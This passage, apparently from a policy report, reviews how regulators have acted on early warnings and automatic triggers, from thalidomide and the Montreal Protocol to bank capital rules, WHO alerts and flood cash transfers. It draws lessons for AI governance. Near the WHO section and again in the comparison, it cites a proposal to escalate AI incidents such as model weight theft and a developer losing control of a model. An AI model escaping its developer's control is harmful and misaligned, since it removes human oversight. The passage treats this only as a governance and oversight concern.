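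That was late even for reactive regulation as this field defines it, since the harm was already well documented in 1954. The fossil fuel industry, by contrast, had a forecast. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, said that carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25% by 2000 and named melting ice caps and rising seas as possible consequences. Exxon's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

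Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent experts should be able to check what companies know about their products, though they don't assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Access to internal research would certainly have helped, but secrecy explains only part of the delay. Academic researchers had published the main findings on smoking by 1954, and academic climate projections agreed with Exxon's. Casper and colleagues put more weight on organised efforts to create doubt, and list acid rain and the ozone layer as other debates in which industry promoted biased science to delay regulation. Disclosure would probably have achieved little against that tactic unless an authority had to act on it.

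### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the 1970s, molecular biologists restricted their own work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before it had harmed anyone. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. By 1973 a new method had made such experiments much easier, so many more laboratories could attempt them.

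In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that they had not shown the risk was real. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. Precautions for the riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

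In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow them, so the agency didn't need a new statute. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977, but none passed.

NIH also paid for experiments to test whether the fears were justified. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria hardly ever caused an infection. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments from them by the early 1980s.

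In hindsight this looks like a false alarm, but one that did fairly little harm. It delayed a narrow class of experiments by seven months and then burdened laboratories with expensive containment for several years. The scientists had kept the problem manageable by concentrating on laboratory accidents and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes. They also worked mostly in universities and had little money at stake. Berg warned in *Nature* in 2008 that this approach would come too late in a field that company scientists already dominated. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well.

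### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty is the usual example of governments acting on a scientific prediction, and it partly deserves that reputation. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet measured any loss, Congress empowered the Environmental Protection Agency in 1977 to act against substances that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

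Manufacturers could switch to other propellants in spray cans cheaply, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foams and electronics cleaning. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was rising again.

In March 1985, governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that contained no limits on CFCs. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

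It is hard to say how much the ozone hole contributed to the agreement. Scientists still disputed its cause during the negotiations, and some blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately set the hole aside and relied on models of the global ozone layer. The aircraft measurements that linked the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. Still, news of the hole had made the danger vivid to voters and ministers, and that probably had some effect.

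The next steps were more clearly a reaction to damage. Once scientists had established its cause, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Prediction alone had led a few countries to ban CFC spray cans, but it took visible damage to get a worldwide phase-out.

Governments could tighten the limits so fast because the protocol's drafters had planned for revisions. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the cuts for any chemical already on the list, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. An adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment that each country has to ratify. The negotiators therefore didn't have to settle in 1987 how dangerous CFCs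 were, and could accept a cut that many scientists thought too small, knowing they could revise it later.

### The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the cause as swine flu, similar to the virus believed to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the health secretary commissioned from two Harvard professors, is the best account of what followed. By March, investigators had found one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix, and no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

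The forecast of a pandemic rested largely on experts' theories that major changes in the influenza virus led to pandemics and came about once a decade. On 13 February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics had begun in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, and that the next was therefore due in 1979. He conceded that this reading, based on only three dates, was "perhaps simplistic".

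Officials also had a deadline. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the following winter's supply. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer, then director of the CDC, and Millar, who ran the programme, recall that if farmers slaughtered the roosters as usual, production could not resume for several months. On 13 March Sencer recommended vaccinating the entire population, arguing that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress provided about $137 million.

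Vaccination began on 1 October, nearly seven months after Sencer's memo, partly because children did not respond to a single dose and partly because the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, but an official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." In August an unexplained illness killed a number of men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratory tests ruled out influenza within days, but Congress still passed the liability law in a week. Officials had launched the programme entirely on a forecast, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought the law might have remained stuck without this unrelated outbreak.

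About 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 additional cases. The Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

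Neustadt and Fineberg blamed specialists' overconfidence in theories "spun from meagre evidence", and a commitment to deciding more than officials had to. The egg supply set a deadline for manufacturing the vaccine but not for injecting it, yet Sencer treated the two as one decision in his memo. A member of his own advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they propose that Sencer should have made mass vaccination conditional on a second outbreak of a given size. Buying the vaccine and then waiting to see whether the virus spread would have been a practical use of the option value of waiting.

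They also found that none of the officials responsible had estimated the probability of a pandemic. Almost every expert except Kilbourne thought one less likely than not, but Sencer and the assistant health secretary were proud of refusing to give a probability. The president heard only that a pandemic was possible, which remained true however many months passed without a case. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that programmes based on such limited data should have fixed points for formal re-evaluation.

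Sencer and Millar defend the decision, arguing that influenza could have spread faster than officials could vaccinate and that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated everyone within two months of a second outbreak. That looks optimistic, because vaccinating all 218 million Americans at the programme's actual pace would have taken about 48 weeks, although more people would presumably have come forward if the disease had been spreading. Stockpiling was probably still the better choice, but it would also have been risky. The World Health Organization recommended waiting, but *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the "Lessons" of 1976* (2010) attributes that advice largely to member states' limited capacity to make vaccine, so it is weak evidence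 that the organization had better judgement.

### What the early actors had in common

The four cases of early action resemble one another in several ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the forecast.

| Early action | Who had to cooperate | Alternatives | Source of authority | Way to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of thalidomide | One company | Other sedatives | Review before sale under the 1938 Act | The company could submit new evidence |
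| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Mostly laboratories with NIH funding | Weakened bacteria, later experiments | Conditions on grants | NIH could rewrite the guidelines |
| CFC limits | A small number of chemical companies | Other propellants, later other coolants | Clean Air Act in the US, a new treaty elsewhere | Vote of the parties |
| Swine flu vaccination | Four vaccine makers and the state health departments | A stockpile | New money and a new liability law | No planned review |

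Regulators of tobacco and fossil fuels faced obstacles that better forecasts would not have removed. Tens of millions of smokers were addicted and had no easy substitute, whole economies ran on oil and coal, and the FDA had no general authority over cigarettes until 2009.

The swine flu case shows that these conditions explain how quickly a government can act, not whether it should. With few producers and a president's support, officials could take extensive action on a weak forecast. A good outcome depends more on being able to revise the decision. Both the biologists and the CDC feared something that didn't happen, but NIH could loosen its rules as the evidence came in, while the CDC couldn't undo vaccinations it had already given. The CDC did have a good system for monitoring side effects, which led it to stop the programme after ten weeks. Sencer and Millar call that system the programme's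 "Trojan horse", but without it far more people might have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases are famous because they ended in a disaster, a triumph or an embarrassment. Historians rarely write about warnings that officials ignored and that came to nothing, so the cases can't show how often warnings are right. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments at which regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a reasonable way to look for lessons but makes such moments seem more common than they are.

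Harm that a regulator prevents is also usually invisible. Thalidomide is a rare exception because other countries sold the drug, which allows a comparison. No such comparison shows what would have happened if biologists had ignored Berg's letter, although the later experiments suggest that little would have. The people who tell these stories also often have a stake in them. Ballentine worked for the FDA, Sencer and Millar were defending their own programme, and Joseph Califano, the secretary who commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg, had dismissed Sencer.

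The greatest difficulty in applying these histories to AI is speed. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars in 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society could tolerate that delay with cars but not with AI. Software can do damage much faster. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. Even the fast regulatory responses seem slow by comparison. If an AI indicator doubles every four months, as in the earlier hypothetical, it would quadruple in the eight months that Congress took to pass the 1938 Act. In the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's prediction and the Montreal Protocol, it would double 39 times.

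## The record of automatic triggers in banking, public health and flood defence

Much of the delay in those histories came after the evidence was available, while officials and legislators argued about what to do. A trigger should remove that delay, because someone has already chosen the threshold and the action. Banks, health ministries and flood engineers have used such rules for years, so there is a record of whether triggers fire, whether they fire early enough and whether people obey them.

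### Prompt corrective action in American banking

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties a regulator's duties to a bank's capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors or the government fund that insures them. The law puts every bank in one of five categories. These were the limits during the 2008 financial crisis:

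| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or new managers |
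| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The first two ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond counts for less than a business loan. Tier 1 is the most dependable kind of capital, mainly shareholders' equity, and the leverage ratio compares it with all of the bank's assets. A bank that fails any one test drops to the lower category.

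The financial crisis was the rule's first hard test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), covers the 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and only 30 were still open and in reasonable health at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold. The trigger fired before about 92% of the failures, but the insurance fund still lost money on every one of the 270 banks. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the banks that had not crossed a threshold. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition, the rule seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

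The trigger fired late because a bank's capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses, which happens after borrowers have stopped paying. Nearly half of the failures came after the bank had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and 39 banks were already in the lowest category when the rule first applied to them. GAO had warned in 2007, before nearly all of these failures, that capital was a lagging indicator. Non-compliance by regulators was not the main problem, since the same review found that they generally took the steps the law required.

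Other indicators had worsened much earlier. In the first quarter of 2008, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at the banks that went on to fail, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1.25% at comparable banks. GAO found that regulators had put 82.5% of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days' warning. But being on the watch list didn't require anyone to act. GAO checked the records of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, and half had faced no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. For later failures the share fell to about 22%.

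Regulators thus had a forecast about 21 months ahead but were not required to act on it, and the measure that did require action changed too late. GAO recommended additional triggers, for instance for bad loans or for lending too much to one sector. Such triggers can cause false alarms. In early 2008, GAO's statistical model put the average chance of failing within a year at 20% for banks that would later fail without crossing a capital threshold, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Since a bank with a 20% chance of failing will survive the year four times out of five, closing it automatically would be indefensible, but automatically stopping it from growing might well pass the break-even test.

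GAO's comparison probably understates what the rule achieved because it covers only banks that failed. It leaves out any that raised capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. The officials also said the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids, and helps state regulators resist pressure to keep a bank open.

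### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 without coming near a capital threshold. By then regulators had added a test of common equity, the strictest measure of capital. To count as well capitalised, a bank needed common equity of at least 6.5% of its risk-weighted assets. SVB's parent company had 12.1% at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives an average of 10% for other large banks, so SVB looked safer than its peers by this measure.

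SVB had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them to maturity, so most of the losses were not deducted from SVB's capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) reports that such bonds accounted for 85% of the losses on SVB's securities. The other 15% came to about $2.5 billion, so the 85% must have been roughly $14 billion, about as much as the parent company's entire common equity of $13.7 billion.

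On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that they asked for $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. SVB went from well capitalised to closed in two days, so a rule requiring closure within 90 days of a bank crossing a capital threshold would not have been triggered in time.

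A better capital measure might not have helped. The Federal Reserve calculated that the parent's capital ratio would have been 10.4% instead of 12.1% if it had counted losses on the bonds it was free to sell. The Congressional Research Service points out that the parent would still have been well capitalised. Stricter accounting also gives banks a reason to reclassify their bonds. According to a study the Service cites, banks moved $900 billion of securities into the held-to-maturity category in 2022, which hid $175 billion of losses.

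A different indicator, the liquidity coverage ratio, would have fired almost a year earlier. Banks subject to it must hold enough easily sold assets to meet 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The Federal Reserve estimates that SVB's ratio was already 99.3% at the end of March 2022, just under the required 100%, and 82.6% at the end of February 2023. SVB did not have to comply, because Congress had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and the Federal Reserve had changed its own rules to match. Compliance alone would not have saved the bank, since the shortfall in February was about $14 billion and customers tried to withdraw ten times as much. A public breach in 2022 might have forced SVB to change course, but it might also have started the run sooner.

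Supervisors had evidence of the bank's problems before it failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a monitoring report from the first half of 2022 rated the bank high risk for its mix of deposits, but only medium risk for its bond losses. At the end of 2022, 31 supervisory findings were still open. According to the inspector general, the bank's overall rating stayed satisfactory until August 2022. Supervisors were still preparing an enforcement action when the bank failed. Private investors did no better with the published figures, and only one of the 24 stock analysts who covered the company on 1 March 2023 recommended selling.

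The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that regulators had considered but not adopted the additional triggers GAO proposed in 2011. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) therefore asked Congress to require them by law. Congress had not done so by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for moving from a warning to an enforcement action. The indicator has not changed despite two waves of bank failures, which suggests that whoever writes a trigger should expect the first version to stay in place for a long time.

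### The countercyclical capital buffer

After the 2008 crisis, central banks and regulators tried a trigger intended to give earlier warning. The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III agreement of 2010, is extra capital that banks build up while lending is booming and can use when the boom ends. Regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for setting the buffer. The gap is the ratio of household and business debt to national income, minus that ratio's long-run trend. In the past, it tended to widen several years before a banking crisis.

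Under the guide, the suggested buffer is zero for a gap of up to 2 percentage points above trend. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so the suggested buffer for a gap of 6 points is 1.25%. Banks normally get up to a year to comply with an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

Unlike prompt corrective action, the guide isn't binding. A national authority must publicly take account of the gap but makes the final decision, an arrangement that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls "guided discretion". Most authorities used that discretion to leave the buffer at zero. At the end of 2019, only about a dozen countries and territories had a buffer above zero in force, nearly all of them in Europe, with Hong Kong the main exception. The buffer was 2.5% in Norway and Sweden and 0.25% in France. The United States and China had never raised theirs,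 although the Bank for International Settlements put China's gap at about 30 percentage points in early 2016, three times the level at which the guide reaches its maximum.

Ignoring the guide was sometimes reasonable. The long-run trend includes past booms, so after a large boom the gap can stay negative for years even if new risks are growing. The Bank of England preferred its own judgement, so Britain had a 1% buffer in 2019 even though its gap was well below zero. Ignoring the guide is harder to defend in countries where the gap was high and the authority still did nothing.

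In March 2020 the countries that had built up a capital buffer could release it. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero on 11 March, and Sweden followed within days. The pandemic did not arise from a lending boom, so the indicator had not predicted it, but the capital was still available to absorb losses. Several authorities have since decided to keep a positive buffer in normal times, so they depend less on the forecast. This seems sensible, given that officials were reluctant to act on the trigger.

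### Notifiable diseases and the COVID-19 declaration

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, require a government to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. The government must do so within 24 hours of assessing the case. This trigger needs very little evidence, because nobody has to have died and officials don't have to judge how far the disease might spread.

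For everything else, they answer four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? Two yes answers are enough to require a notification.

COVID-19 was a new disease and so was not on the short list. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website, and then had to ask China for details. The next step, declaring a public health emergency of international concern, has no numerical threshold. The WHO Director-General decides after hearing a committee of experts. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. He declared the emergency when it met again on 30 January. In that week the number of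 confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because of wider testing.

An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by the first meeting of WHO's emergency committee, a week before WHO made one. That delay mattered less than the inaction that followed the declaration. A declaration allows WHO to issue recommendations, but governments may ignore them, and many did little until March. The panel called February 2020 a lost month.

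In 2024 WHO's members created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It might attract more attention than the existing emergency declaration, but it still depends on the Director-General's judgement and doesn't compel governments to follow WHO's advice.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) treat the always-notify list as a model for reporting AI incidents. They think raising an alarm before any harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the cause and the damage. A stolen model might meet all three conditions, including the last, since the developer would know about the theft but not what the thieves did next.

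### The World Bank's pandemic bond

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed that emergency funding could arrive as slowly as official declarations. The World Bank responded with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, whose insurance window paid out by formula. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the written conditions. That money would then go to the poorest countries without a donors' conference or a vote.

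The conditions for payment differed by disease. An Ebola outbreak had to cause at least 250 confirmed deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. A coronavirus outbreak had to have begun at least 12 weeks earlier and caused deaths in more than one country, and the number of cases had to be still rising.

An Ebola outbreak that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. The insurance window paid nothing, because the disease caused only a handful of deaths in neighbouring Uganda, too few to trigger a payment. Congo's efforts to contain the virus at the border therefore helped to prevent it from receiving the money. A separate, discretionary cash window paid out about $60 million. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bond failed because of its design.

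The bond did pay out for COVID-19. On 17 April 2020 the firm that checked the figures confirmed that the outbreak had met the conditions for payment, and the facility released $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus. It divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. By then eleven weeks had passed since WHO declared the emergency, and there were more than two million confirmed cases. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second bond.

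The trigger worked as the contract specified, and no one could have persuaded the investors to withhold payment or pay early, but the conditions were flawed. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so the waiting period prevented payment early on, when a small amount of money could have helped most. Investors wanted conditions that were rare and easy to verify. Counts of confirmed deaths met both requirements, but they are a very late sign of an epidemic.

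### Thames Estuary 2100

London's flood planners have more time, and they have used it to plan backwards from the danger. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, covers the Thames Barrier, a set of steel gates across the river, and 350 kilometres of walls and embankments. The plan protects 1.42 million people, according to *Taking an adaptive approach* by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. The agency tracks ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes.

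Each decision point is the rise in sea level that would make the existing wall too low, minus the rise expected while a higher one is planned and built. Suppose a wall will be too low once the sea has risen 60 centimetres, the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, and a higher wall takes 30 years to plan and build. The sea will rise 24 centimetres during the work, so the decision is due when the rise reaches 36 centimetres. If the sea speeds up to 12 millimetres a year, it will rise 36 centimetres during the work, and the decision is due at 24 centimetres. The engineers therefore have to keep measuring both the level and the rate.

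The first full review, published in 2023, changed several of the dates. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main ones:

| | Plan of 2012 | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
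| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new arrangement working | 2070 | 2070 |

London still needs a new or improved barrier by the same date, but the decision is now due ten years earlier because the agency allows 30 years between decision and completion instead of 20. The planning time for the downstream defences doubled or tripled for a similar reason. The planners had been about right about sea levels but had underestimated how long their own work would take, which is an easy mistake in any calculation of this kind.

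The upstream date is a more complicated case because there are two explanations for the change. The Environment Agency's press release attributed it to faster sea-level rise and better climate models. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan expected, and points instead to how often the barrier has to close. These explanations are compatible, but the second is more specific. Operators close the barrier when a high tide threatens the walls upstream, so higher walls would let it stay open on more tides. Brand and Haigh report that closures have to average no more than 50 a year to leave time for maintenance, and that a simulation of future tides, storm surges and river flows led the planners to change a deadline. If the agency had tracked only the sea level, it might have kept the 2065 date.

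It is too early to call the plan a success. No major deadline has arrived yet, and so far the planners have responded to their triggers by changing dates on paper. The agency also depends on landowners, local authorities and future governments' budgets to carry out the work. It does keep to its review schedule, and in August 2026 it published a summary of the 15-year monitoring.

### How the triggers compare, and what carries over to AI

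| Trigger | Does the indicator lead or lag? | Is the action mandatory? | Who can override it? | How is it revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | Lags | Yes | Regulators, within narrow limits | Regulators adjust the ratios, but the reliance on capital has lasted since 1991 |
| Countercyclical buffer | Leads by years, with errors | No | The national authority | The authority usually reviews the rate every quarter |
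| Always-notify diseases | Leads, since one case is enough | Yes, but only a report | Nobody, though WHO can't punish silence | WHO's members amend the treaty |
| WHO emergency declaration | No fixed indicator | No | The Director-General, and then each government | WHO's members amend the treaty |
| Pandemic bond | Lags | Yes | Nobody | Not until the bond expires |
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Leads by decades | No | The Environment Agency and the government | Monitoring every five years and a full review about every ten |

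Only the always-notify list combines an early indicator with a mandatory action, and that action is notifying the World Health Organization. Elsewhere, lawmakers and investors accepted automatic responses only to late evidence, and officials with early evidence remained free to do nothing. There is a good reason for this, since a false alarm could close a sound bank. But it means there is no record of an expensive measure taking effect automatically on an early warning, as some people hope AI thresholds will make possible.

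The always-notify list is therefore the easiest of these to copy. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation for three kinds of event: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Reporting such an event is a small burden, even if the event turns out to be harmless. The weakness, which COVID-19 exposed, is that a list covers only dangers somebody has already named, and an AI system may well do something new. A government that copied the list would also need the four questions, or something like them, for events not on it.

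Prompt corrective action imposes increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. Similar steps would suit AI, but AI has no good equivalent of the capital ratio. Banks report their capital every quarter under common accounting rules, and SVB could still legally keep about $14 billion of losses out of the ratio. AI developers have no common way to report what their models can do. Counting accidents would be simpler, but accident counts would lag behind the risk, just as capital does. An AI regulator that wants mandatory steps would do better to watch several indicators and attach only mild steps to the early ones.

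The countercyclical buffer is a weaker model for AI regulation than its popularity in AI proposals suggests. The guide for setting it depends on decades of lending data and several past crises to test it against, and advanced AI has neither. The buffer's history also suggests that an authority with full discretion will often leave the safeguard at zero during a boom, when caution is unpopular. The practice of giving banks long notice of an increase but immediate relief from a cut is worth keeping. For AI the notice would have to be much shorter, because a year's notice could take up all the time between the warning and the harm.

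The pandemic bond offers even less guidance for regulating technology. It paid out after people had died, and investors could price it because there were records of past epidemics. It does show that a trigger can come too late when the people who write its conditions care more about avoiding a false alarm than about acting in time.

The subtraction behind the Thames plan applies unchanged to AI, but the danger threshold is much less certain and the time available is much shorter. Engineers can measure the height of a flood wall, but nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system becomes dangerous. The Thames planners check the evidence every five years towards a deadline 58 years after the plan began, which gives them about a dozen checks. With 12 months of warning, a regulator would have to check every month to get as many.

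## Trials and statistical studies of how people and governments use warnings

A trigger is hard to judge from its history alone, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. This is easier where warnings are frequent, because researchers can compare people who received help early with people who received it late, or places that have had many false alarms with places that have had few. Most of this evidence comes from floods, droughts and tornadoes.

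### Cash sent on a flood forecast

Aid agencies usually pay flood victims after the water has gone down. In July 2020 the United Nations' World Food Programme tried to pay people along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before the flood peaked.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the trigger's two stages. The first was a forecast, ten days ahead, that the river would probably exceed a flow it reaches about once in five years and stay above it for three days. That forecast came on 4 July and started only preparations, such as phoning the households on WFP's lists to check how to pay them. The second stage required a five-day forecast that the water at one gauging station would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. That forecast came on 11 July and released the money, which a UN emergency fund had set aside in advance.

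WFP began paying three days later. It sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food, through a mobile phone wallet. On average the money arrived seven days before the water peaked in the recipient's area. For the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

WFP had time to sign up only one wallet company, bKash, so it left out households without a working bKash account. Pople and colleagues used those households as a comparison group, although WFP had not chosen the recipients at random. Ten to twelve weeks after the transfer, they surveyed by phone 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had left out. Children had eaten at least three meals the day before in 80% of the unpaid households, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher in the paid households. Paid households rated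 their lives at about 2.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 for unpaid households. They were also more likely to have moved their livestock out of the flood's way (about 21%, compared with 17%), so the money, or the warning that came with it, changed what people did before the water peaked.

The most striking result is less certain. In a smaller survey five months after the transfer, 29% of households that received no money recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating during the flood, and households that received it were 62% less likely to report this. An earlier version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), put the reduction at 36%. Another early version reported that acting one day earlier improved welfare. The 2026 article treats that result as only exploratory, because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes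 tested.

The two groups were similar, though the paid households had slightly more schooling, and there were no data on anyone's income or assets before the flood. The larger limitation is that the unpaid households had received nothing from WFP by the time of the main survey, so the study compares early cash with no cash. It can't show whether the same sum would have done as much good a month or two later.

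### Early payment compared with late payment of the same sum

To answer that question, *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to early or late payment. Within each country, households received the same amount whether they were paid early or late, $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. In Bangladesh's July 2024 flood, the early group was paid two days before the peak and the late group about a month after it. In Nepal's October 2022 flood, the early payments started two days after the peak, and the late ones followed about six weeks after it.

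The first survey took place when only the early group had received its money. With the two countries combined, that group scored 1.1 points (2.4%) higher on a standard index of diet and 6.8% lower on an index of desperate measures such as skipping meals. Its symptoms of depression and anxiety were 0.1 standard deviations lower. These gains are modest, and it is unsurprising that people with cash were better off than people still waiting for it.

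In the more informative survey, taken after both groups had been paid, the two were about level on diet and mental health. If early payment had merely moved the benefit forward, the late group should have been ahead, since its money was more recent. Allowing for the margin of error, the late group could have been ahead by only about 0.4 points on the diet index, less than the 1.1 points by which it had trailed. Christian and colleagues conclude that the early gain did not lead to a later loss. That seems right for Bangladesh, where the surveys came about two weeks after each payment. In Nepal, the second survey came six weeks after the late payment and may have missed a short-lived improvement.

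By the final survey, little difference remained. Early payment spared people some weeks of hardship but did not put them on a lasting path out of poverty.

Two features of the trial limit what it shows about forecasts. In Nepal, the "early" money arrived after the flood peaked, so the Nepal half of the experiment is evidence for reacting quickly. Christian and colleagues also chose all the recipients before the flood, and the villages then all received the same warning and went through the same flood, so the trial leaves out the cost of paying the wrong people or paying for a flood that never comes. That cost is the main argument for waiting.

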